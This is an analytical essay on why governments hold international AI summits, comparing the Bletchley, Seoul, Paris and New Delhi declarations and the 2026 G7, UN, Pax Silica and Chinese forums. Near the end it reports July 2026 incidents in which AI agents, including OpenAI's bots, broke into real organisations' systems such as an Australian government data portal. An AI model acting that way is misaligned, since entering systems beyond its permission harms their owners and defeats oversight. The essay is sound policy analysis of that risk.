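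So concern about risk was probably genuine, and it decided what the summit was about. It explains less well why Britain hosted, since several governments could have heard the same warnings. Britain had the laboratories' attention and a strong research community but, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out, it lacked America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Calling a meeting was one of the few ways it could lead. The summit also suited a prime minister who enjoyed the subject, had little time left in office and wanted something to show for leaving the EU.

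It is less certain how much the boom itself contributed. The Lords proposed the same idea in Britain in 2018, before ChatGPT, and no summit followed. This suggests that the excitement of 2023 was necessary, or at least a great help, but the comparison is rough because Brexit occupied most of the government's attention in 2018 and 2019. The warnings and the boom also arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from Bletchley whether a boom without warnings would have been enough.

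Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the British side, so it is of little use in explaining why 27 other governments accepted the invitation. Some may have come for access to the companies, or because the Americans and the Chinese would be there. Before the delegates left, South Korea and France had agreed to host further summits in 2024, and their reasons may have differed from Sunak's.

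## Seoul, Paris and New Delhi: how the agenda changed

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, less than seven months after Bletchley. Safety was still the main subject, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), and delegates again discussed AI systems that might escape human control. But the summit's name no longer included the word "safety", which was now one of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

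Leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals" in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). By innovation they meant policies that help people create and use AI. Their aims for inclusivity included narrowing gaps in access between and within countries, respecting different languages and cultures, and hearing from a wider range of people. They did not explain which goal should come first when two conflict, as can happen when a safety test delays a useful product.

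### Seoul: thresholds and company promises

Governments signed two main texts in Seoul. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States) and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the signatories. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is on neither Seoul list.

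The ministers went further on severe risks than governments had at Bletchley. They agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without precautions, such as the ability to help people build biological or chemical weapons. The ministers did not set any thresholds in Seoul and promised only to work on proposals over the following months. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), an annex to their declaration, the leaders also affirmed the importance of working together on safety research.

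Sixteen AI companies made more specific promises in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises them as three outcomes for the companies to achieve. They should manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their methods to outsiders, including governments. In practice each company promised to:

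- publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks, in time for the next summit in France;
- assess those risks before it released a model and while people were using it;
- decide at what point a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company could reduce it;
- refrain from developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk below that point.

The signatories included companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, so at least one Chinese developer accepted obligations on severe risk in Seoul even though the Chinese government did not.

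A company that promises to withhold any model exceeding a risk limit is agreeing to forgo income, which fits concern about risk better than pursuit of AI's benefits. But the company gives up nothing until it has a profitable model that exceeds the limit. Each company also sets its own limit and judges whether its models exceed it, and the commitments contain no penalty for breaking them.

The record of earlier promises was mixed. At the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The institute later tested some frontier models before release.

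### Paris: the "Action" summit

France had settled on the name "AI Action Summit" by May 2024, when the leaders in Seoul used it in the last paragraph of their declaration. The change of name therefore came before two events in January 2025 that might seem to explain it. Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, which prompted governments to rush to support national champions.

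Work on the agenda also began early, with more than 800 people from companies, research institutes and non-governmental organisations meeting in preparatory groups from the summer of 2024, according to the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The summit's five themes were AI in public service, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers placed safety under "trust" and planned to discuss the first International AI Safety Report there. France's three main objectives did not include addressing catastrophic risk. They were to give many users access to reliable AI, to make the technology less damaging to the environment, and to make its governance effective and inclusive.

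President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, at least ten times the number the British had expected at Bletchley. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, called it an "AI festival" with glitzy corporate events and a late-night dance party, whereas the mood at Bletchley had been "decidedly sober".

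France also used the occasion to sell itself. On its summit page, the French foreign ministry called the country "a global leader in artificial intelligence", advertised its 600 AI start-ups and announced a business day for companies and investors. The largest announcements were commercial:

| Announcement | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in France | About €109 billion | Private investors, including backers from the Emirates and the Canadian firm Brookfield |
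| InvestAI, an EU programme | €200 billion, of which €20 billion for four large computing centres | An EU initiative |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion over five years | More than 60 European companies and their investors |
| Current AI, a foundation for AI "public goods" | $400 million | Governments, philanthropies and companies |

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives the French total. These figures are pledges and targets, and some may overlap, so a combined total would be unreliable. Still, the private money for France alone was more than 200 times the sum for Current AI, the main public-interest project. At Bletchley, the most prominent sum had been public money for testing models.

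Macron himself pitched France to investors in his speech at the end of the first day (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He greeted entrepreneurs and investors along with ministers and heads of state, and told them that French nuclear power stations could supply the electricity AI companies need. He said Europe was "back in the race" but still "too slow" for investors, and he called on the EU to simplify its rules.

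The American vice-president, JD Vance, went further the next day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. He said that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings", and that industry leaders who worried about this had missed the point. He also warned other countries against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI, which many listeners took to mean China, which was also at the summit. His predecessor had complained fifteen months earlier that Britain's idea of risk was too narrow, whereas Vance objected to making risk the central concern.

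### Two refusals and a disputed count

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, but the two governments behaved quite differently. Some reports treated the two refusals as the same. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), for example, gives national interests and regulation as reasons for both.

The US government did not immediately give a reason for not signing the statement, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported. Vance's speech, the best available guide, suggests that the Americans wanted less international governance of AI. A British spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions about national security, according to HRD. Britain agreed with much of the text and signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability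 and cybersecurity. Another spokesperson said that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest.

Britain complained that the text did too little about the dangers of AI, while the American vice-president complained that governments were worrying about them too much. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public disagreement with the new administration in Washington, although it did not officially give this as a reason. Its stated reason is consistent with its decision later that month to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

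The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) officially lists 58 countries as signatories, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names. News reports and campaign groups give higher totals. HRD gives 64 signatories, RSF's *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* gives 62, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 61 countries and two international bodies.

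Part of the confusion comes from longer lists that mix governments with other supporters. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries, including the AI company Hugging Face and several research institutes. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The Élysée told reporters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so 61 could be right for a later date. The published official lists support a figure of 58.

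Those 58 countries, which included China and India, endorsed a text about wider access to AI, good jobs, energy use and the danger of a few companies controlling the market. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The text does not mention frontier models or severe risks. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) welcomed the passage on information, which the Seoul Declaration had lacked, but pointed out that governments had committed to no concrete measures.

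### New Delhi: the largest summit

India had co-chaired the Paris meeting and became the first country of the Global South to host a summit in the series. More than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi in February 2026, with over 20 heads of state and about 60 ministers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind came too. Alongside the talks, over 300 exhibitors from 30 countries showed their products at a trade fair, which the organisers extended by a day because so many people wanted to attend. (One university presented a Chinese-made robot dog as its own work, and officials told it to leave.)

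The Indian government organised the summit around three "sutras", or principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven "chakras", or themes. The declaration, available on Vikaspedia, has a passage on each theme. In most of these passages, governments also took note of a voluntary scheme or document.

| Theme | Main idea | Voluntary scheme or document |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable connectivity and access to AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
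| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security as a basis for trust and economic benefit | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| AI for science | Research equipment and collaboration for more countries | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
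| Access for social empowerment | Knowledge and services for all parts of society | A platform for exchanging practices |
| Human capital development | Skills, retraining and public understanding | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilient, efficient and innovative systems | Less energy use and cheaper AI | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

Safety remains in the third theme, where governments spoke of security and "industry-led voluntary measures", but they did not take up the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to develop. The companies' pledges also changed, at least in name. Companies made Frontier AI *Safety* Commitments in Seoul, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that the New Delhi pledges were called Frontier AI *Impact* Commitments.

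The investment figures in New Delhi were even larger than in Paris. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the event a "grand success" and said it had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) reports another $20 billion for "deep tech", companies built on difficult scientific research.

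A host has an incentive to announce the largest total it can, and some of the money may not have depended on the summit. Microsoft, for instance, told the meeting that it was "on track" to invest $50 billion in lower-income countries by 2030, which suggests the plan was already under way. The Indian government's contribution was more concrete, a plan to add over 20,000 specialised AI chips to the 38,000 it already made available to Indian users.

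The declaration appeared late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number of signatories is easier to establish than for Paris, because the Indian government explained how it changed. Vaishnaw said that the first 88 signatories were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, bringing the total to 91. That total consists of 89 countries and two organisations, and Global Government Forum's count of 89 countries and the EU differs only in leaving out one organisation.

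The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, while China signed both times. Signing the Indian text meant agreeing to less. The Paris statement supported a UN dialogue on AI governance and warned against market concentration, which in practice means the dominance of American companies. Neither point appears under the seven themes of the New Delhi text, which describes nearly every initiative as voluntary. Weeks earlier, the Trump administration had withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report, so its signature probably does not mean that it had accepted the summits' original purpose.

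### The four declarations compared

The table below gives each text's reason for meeting, taken from its opening, and counts the remaining paragraphs by main subject. Paragraphs about preventing or managing damage count as harm, and those about access, growth, skills or useful applications count as gain. The last column is for paragraphs that give harm and gain similar weight or deal with procedure. The Seoul figures cover the leaders' declaration without its annex. For New Delhi, the opening is the preamble published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), and the conclusion and each theme count as one paragraph each.

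| Text | Reason given at the start | Harm | Gain | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | AI offers "enormous global opportunities", and people must develop it safely to realise them | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI is making "unprecedented advancements" that affect economies and societies | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Paris, 2025 | AI is a "major paradigm shift", and governments want to serve the public interest and narrow digital divides | 1 | 2 | 2 |
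| New Delhi, 2026 | AI is at an "inflection point", and humanity should share its benefits | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The long central paragraph of the Paris statement counts as gain because most of it concerns access, innovation and growth, but it also includes plans to monitor AI's effects on energy and jobs, so a stricter reader might move it to the last column. The trend would remain either way. The word "risk" or "risks" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text, four times in the Seoul Declaration, once in the Paris statement, and not at all in New Delhi's themes or conclusion.

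The opening lines are a poor guide to governments' motives. None of the four texts starts with a danger, not even the one from a summit with "safety" in its name. Diplomats seem to begin routinely with opportunity, perhaps because every government can agree on it.

The largest fall in the share of paragraphs about harm came between Bletchley and Seoul, in less than seven months. This was partly because of how the South Koreans and the British divided the work, with the toughest language in Seoul going into the ministers' statement and the companies' commitments. In Paris and New Delhi, no government text of similar weight covered what the main declaration left out.

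### Was gain the motive all along?

Governments may have wanted the economic benefits of AI from the start. On this reading, they raised safety to make a new technology acceptable, and summit hosts dropped the subject once the market no longer needed it. Remarks at two of the summits lend this some support. At Bletchley, the British minister Michelle Donelan told guests that "the biggest risk" was "missing out", and in Paris, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said almost exactly the same thing.

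But this reading does not easily explain what governments paid for or gave up. Britain funded a testing institute and invited a rival power, and the ministers in Seoul agreed to work towards limits on what companies could safely release. A government interested only in growth could have held a trade fair in 2023, as India largely did in 2026. Britain also kept asking for more on security in 2025, under a prime minister from a different party, when signing a friendly text about inclusive AI would have been easier.

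On the other reading, governments started the summits because they feared harm, then turned to seeking benefits as more countries joined and the hosts changed. This fits the texts better, but it combines two causes, the larger membership and the change of hosts. A larger membership cannot have started the shift, because the proportion of the text about harm had already fallen in the Seoul Declaration, which only eleven parties signed, compared with 29 at Bletchley. Those eleven included most of the governments that had first worried about frontier AI.

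The choice of host explains more of the change than outside events do, because each government brought the agenda closer to what it could offer or hoped to get. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity at a meeting it ran jointly with Britain. After the Seoul summit, France chose the name "action" for its own, and then promoted its start-ups and its electricity. India, which had few frontier laboratories but a very large number of potential users, made access the main subject. DeepSeek's model and the change of government in Washington probably affected the mood in Paris, and Vance's speech in particular, but they came too late to set the programme.

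The wider membership may still have made the change harder to reverse. Most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi cannot build a frontier model and have little use for rules about when to withhold one, but they want cheaper computing power and training now. A host that tried to limit the agenda to severe risks again would have to give them another reason to come.

The two readings may apply to different governments. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and others endorsed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley without having to give anything up. They may have wanted access to technology all along, while the British government, which wrote the first draft, was worried about the harm. If so, these countries' motives changed less than the declarations did.

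### Critics and defenders of the wider agenda

Many people who work on AI safety thought the Paris summit had wasted a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, had similar complaints. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, was surprised that policymakers in Paris did not seem to grasp how soon powerful systems might arrive or how disruptive they could be.

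Some of these critics had a stake in the original agenda, but their argument does not depend on who makes it. Frontier models were the one subject that no older forum focused on, so a summit about skills and access adds another meeting on subjects that other forums already cover, and partly reopens the gap that Bletchley filled. The clearest loss is the work on thresholds, which ministers promised in May 2024 and which the Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention.

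Defenders of the wider agenda can answer that Bletchley gave too little time to the harm AI was already doing. France at least put some of that harm on the programme. Its special envoy, Anne Bouverot, opened the Paris summit by admitting that AI's current course was environmentally "unsustainable". Christy Hoffman, who leads the international trade union federation UNI, warned there that productivity gains could turn AI into "yet another engine of inequality". Modi wanted to "democratise technology" so that the Global South would have access to it. A minister from a country without an AI laboratory can do little about a dangerous model in California, but she has to decide how schools, hospitals and employers at home will use AI.

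This is a good argument for discussing more kinds of harm, but a weaker defence of the resulting texts, because the signatories did not commit to much on jobs, energy or inequality either. The Paris statement produced a network of labour-market observatories and another body to study energy use. Many people in New Delhi had hoped that medium-sized powers would find a way to keep AI's benefits from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. Fortune reported that some of them left with mixed feelings because the week had brought plenty of investment but few binding commitments.

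Critics from outside the safety field were harsher. A writer for Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, argued that the round table for chief executives and the leaders' plenary gave multinational companies "parity with sovereign governments", while unions and human rights groups had no equivalent platform. Another argued that India, like France before it, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event. On this view, the summits never really became as inclusive as promised in Seoul, so the wider agenda took the series' focus off safety and gave campaigners little in return.

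Splitting the series into two tracks might satisfy both sides. A small group of governments with advanced AI companies or testing institutes could deal with severe risks, and a large open meeting could deal with access, skills and everyday harms. The second day at Bletchley is a rough precedent, because a smaller group of governments met the companies that day to discuss testing.

The small group would have to include China to cover the main developers, and Britain's second-day meeting did not include it. Countries left outside would have no say over dangers that could still affect them. The split might also make safety easier to neglect, since presidents and prime ministers would probably choose the meeting where they could announce investments. In Seoul, the larger group of ministers, including those from Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, agreed to work on thresholds, so a wide membership does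 not always prevent serious talk about risk.

### Geneva and the Emirates

Switzerland will have to decide how much of each agenda to keep when it hosts the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. It would rather have the responsible ministers attend than heads of government, which could make Geneva more like the second day in Seoul, when ministers agreed the detailed text on severe risks. With fewer leaders there, the series would also lose some of the political weight that distinguished Bletchley from older meetings of officials. The Swiss government has rejected work on a binding agreement and wants to attract AI companies, so a full return to the 2023 agenda looks unlikely.

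The United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, has taken part in both the safety and the investment sides of the summits. It signed the ministers' statement on severe risks in Seoul, and Emirati companies were among those that made the safety commitments. In Paris it was one of the largest investors, with €30 billion to €50 billion expected for a data-centre campus in France.

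## The other AI forums of 2026

The New Delhi summit was one of several international meetings on AI in 2026. Over about six weeks in June and July, the G7, the United States, the United Nations and China each brought governments together to discuss AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes these meetings and summarises a discussion on 23 July in which experts spoke anonymously about the results. It is a briefing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

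All four meetings took place during the same boom, so enthusiasm for AI cannot explain why they differed. The organizers' offers, and which governments accepted them, are better evidence of motive.

| Meeting | Date | Who joined | Main business | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June | G7 leaders, five partner countries, AI executives | Children's safety online, supply chains, infrastructure | Yearly meeting |
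| Pax Silica summit, Washington | 25–26 June | 24 signatories and more than 12 affiliated countries | Supplies of chips and rare earths, AI-led growth | American initiative of December 2025 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | 6–7 July | 163 countries, plus companies, researchers and campaign groups | Access to AI, safety, human rights | UN resolution of August 2025 |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | 17–20 July | 29 countries signed up to a new organisation | Cooperation and development | Chinese proposal of 2025 |

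### The G7 and Pax Silica

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI to the G7 summit, along with several start-ups. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented and trace it to the Paris summit, where France had also brought company heads together with heads of state.

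The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for children. They wanted AI systems to suit the user's age, for instance by having chatbots use different language with children, and they promised joint measures against child sexual abuse material made with AI. They also discussed supply chains and sharing information on AI incidents. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI process, which the G7 had started in 2023, even though officials had updated its reporting framework in May.

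Concern about harm did influence the G7 in 2026, but the clearest commitments dealt with a harm that parents already recognise. The lunch is harder to interpret, because a prime minister might want to meet the head of an AI company to restrain him or to ask for a data centre, and the agenda allowed for both.

The American meeting had a narrower purpose. Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, and its members sign a legally non-binding declaration. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the European Union, joined at the June summit. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership in favour of a "pro-growth approach" to AI. The US government now had its own text on AI opportunity, the subject Vance had said he came to discuss at the Paris summit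 sixteen months earlier.

Of the four meetings, this is the clearest case of benefit-seeking. But several experts in the July discussion wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, because it had no public roadmap and little money relative to its ambitions. The State Department expected to fund three projects with $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

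The same experts reported that many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier AI, after the US government held up the release of Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Some governments may therefore have joined because they worried about losing that access, as well as because they wanted to buy American AI.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance took the longest to arrange. IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces the idea to an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in 2023. Governments committed to the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly established it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

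The United States stayed away from the launch. China supported the project and sided with developing countries, warning that AI governance could otherwise become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, asked for practical steps on infrastructure and skills.

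The first session took place in Geneva in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit and a forum of the World Summit on the Information Society. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states took part, but the UN counted delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. More countries took part than in New Delhi, although the Geneva session was not a leaders' summit.

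Many of these governments came because they depend on AI made in other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that they have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, and that they do not fully control either. This dependence gives them a reason to attend whether they are hopeful or worried about AI. A government that relies on a foreign model for its schools and hospitals wants a lower price and wants to know what happens if the supplier cuts it off.

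This time the United States sent a representative, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for independent scientific evidence and warned against a race to the bottom. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for global governance of AI, controls on autonomous weapons and guaranteed access for developing countries.

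Governments also had a scientific report in front of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the report commissioned at Bletchley, leads it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In their preliminary report, the panel's members made several points that bear on both safety and access:

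- Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late.
- The length of software tasks that AI agents can manage is doubling every four to seven months, and reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.
- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%.
- Countries fall behind when they cannot influence how AI develops, even if they can use it.

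The panel made no policy recommendations because its co-chairs thought they would politicise the evidence. Its report gave governments no excuse to leave safety to others, but it was equally useful to a minister who wanted computing power.

### What governments told the UN they wanted

The UN spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers, technical experts and campaign groups before the Geneva session. It received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to a report on the launch by IT-Online, a South African news site. The transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene* has an announcer at the opening giving the figure as 1,600. Only governments put capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight were also high priorities. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked the UN to continue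 the process after July.

The UN asked governments and everyone else the same question at the same time, and governments gave a different answer. The difference appears useful for establishing why governments meet about AI, but the answers are less of a ranking than they sound.

The relevant question on the form was number 9, which CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international group concerned with digital rights, answered in their joint submission. It asked which themes reflected the respondent's "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The copy that the OECD (2026) filled in lists the options, which come from the General Assembly's resolution:

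- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- making different approaches to governance work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

Respondents could select up to four of the seven themes and did not have to rank them. The theme listed first for a group was therefore probably the one its members selected most often. The launch account does not include the method, percentages or number of governments, so readers cannot tell whether capacity-building led safety among governments by a wide margin or by two or three selections. A government could easily have chosen both.

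The wording of the question also matters, because respondents were asked to name priorities for their own work, which are not necessarily the things they fear or value most. A university laboratory can study model safety, while a ministry in a country without AI companies can train civil servants and buy computing time. The ministry might therefore choose capacity-building even if its minister is very worried about rogue AI. Governments may also have thought that the UN was a good place to ask for money and skills but not to test frontier models.

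It is also unclear which governments answered. The EU and its member states planned to send one joint written input, according to the European Union's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If they did, 27 mostly wealthy countries together counted as at most one respondent, no more than a developing country that replied alone. European governments might well have put safety higher.

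The labels are also hard to sort into fear and hope. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" covers biased hiring tools as well as catastrophes. Capacity-building includes the skills to regulate AI, and CADE reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs stressed the capacity to "develop, shape and govern" AI. A country that wants its own experts to inspect an imported system is trying both to build capacity and to reduce risk.

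The other groups had their own interests. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, wrote that a successful Dialogue would let industry take part "on equal footing with governments". Business groups issued a joint statement in Geneva, and its summary begins with AI adoption, then turns to infrastructure and skills (AfICTA, *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). These priorities are much closer to what governments ticked than to what "most other groups" ticked.

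Despite these reservations, the result is still worth something as evidence. Governments had nothing to lose by ticking safety, which is the respectable answer. If fear of AI were the main reason most of them wanted a worldwide forum, it would be odd for them to be the only group that put something else first. The consultation is fair evidence of what governments hoped to get from the UN in 2026, but poor evidence of what they feared and almost none of why a British prime minister called a summit in 2023.

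The outcome in Geneva was closer to the governments' preference than to everyone else's. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of "emerging convergence" found by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The first is that AI holds promise if countries weigh it against the risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs investment. The third is that human rights, and children above all, need protection, and the fourth is that no government or company can govern AI alone. The safety of the most advanced models was on the agenda but was not one of the four areas.

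Some of the experts in the July discussion thought Geneva had been the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found the talk abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### China's new organisation

The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the organisation will probably have its headquarters. Officials had promised more than 300 product launches at the conference. The Chinese government also issued an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance.

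China presents the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI capability rather than an exclusive club. The experts whose views Tanner and colleagues report noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

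Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation suggest a motive that does not fit easily under benefit-seeking or the host's own interests. Each of the two leading AI powers is trying to gather countries around its own technology. The reward comes partly from AI and partly from having followers. Either power could want that without fearing AI or believing every prediction about it, as long as it believes the other side will gain if it does nothing. Britain had much less to offer in such a contest in 2023, which may be one reason it could invite both powers.

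### Did the July incidents change anything?

In July 2026, news emerged that AI agents had entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests. Governments had already planned all four of the summer's meetings, so none can have been called in response. In June, the G7 leaders had discussed sharing information on AI incidents, which was then still a rather technical subject.

The incidents come closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than the release of ChatGPT does. They were sudden, affected identifiable organisations, and made it seem that something worse could follow. If fear of AI brings governments together, there should be evidence of it in September 2026.

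On 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. The council deals with threats to international peace, so the setting was itself a sign of alarm. The timing was also convenient because world leaders were in New York that week for the General Assembly.

Two days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence" and said the two leaders had agreed on the term.

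The incident channel closely fits the problem that arose in July. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that out-of-control agents became a prominent issue after OpenAI admitted that its bots had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. That is a good reason for two rivals to want a direct line of communication, and the July incidents had made such a situation much easier to imagine.

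Fear may not have caused the talks, though. Trump and Xi were already meeting regularly, mainly about trade. The first AI talks were part of the trade negotiations and took place before Xi reached Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings told reporters that Trump's confidence in this lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks, which is nearly the opposite of acting out of fear.

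The incidents probably affected what the two governments discussed more than whether they met. In late July, experts at the Brookings discussion had doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents. Two months later the two governments agreed to do that. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents provided a problem for a proposal already in circulation, and the leaders' calendar provided the occasion. It is impossible to say whether the channel would have been on the list without the incidents.

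On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord may show that the incidents had alarmed Washington, but because it was between one government and a group of companies, it is not evidence of why governments meet each other.

### What the US–China talks produced

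The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, thought the value of the incident channel would depend on how the governments defined an incident and who staffed each end.

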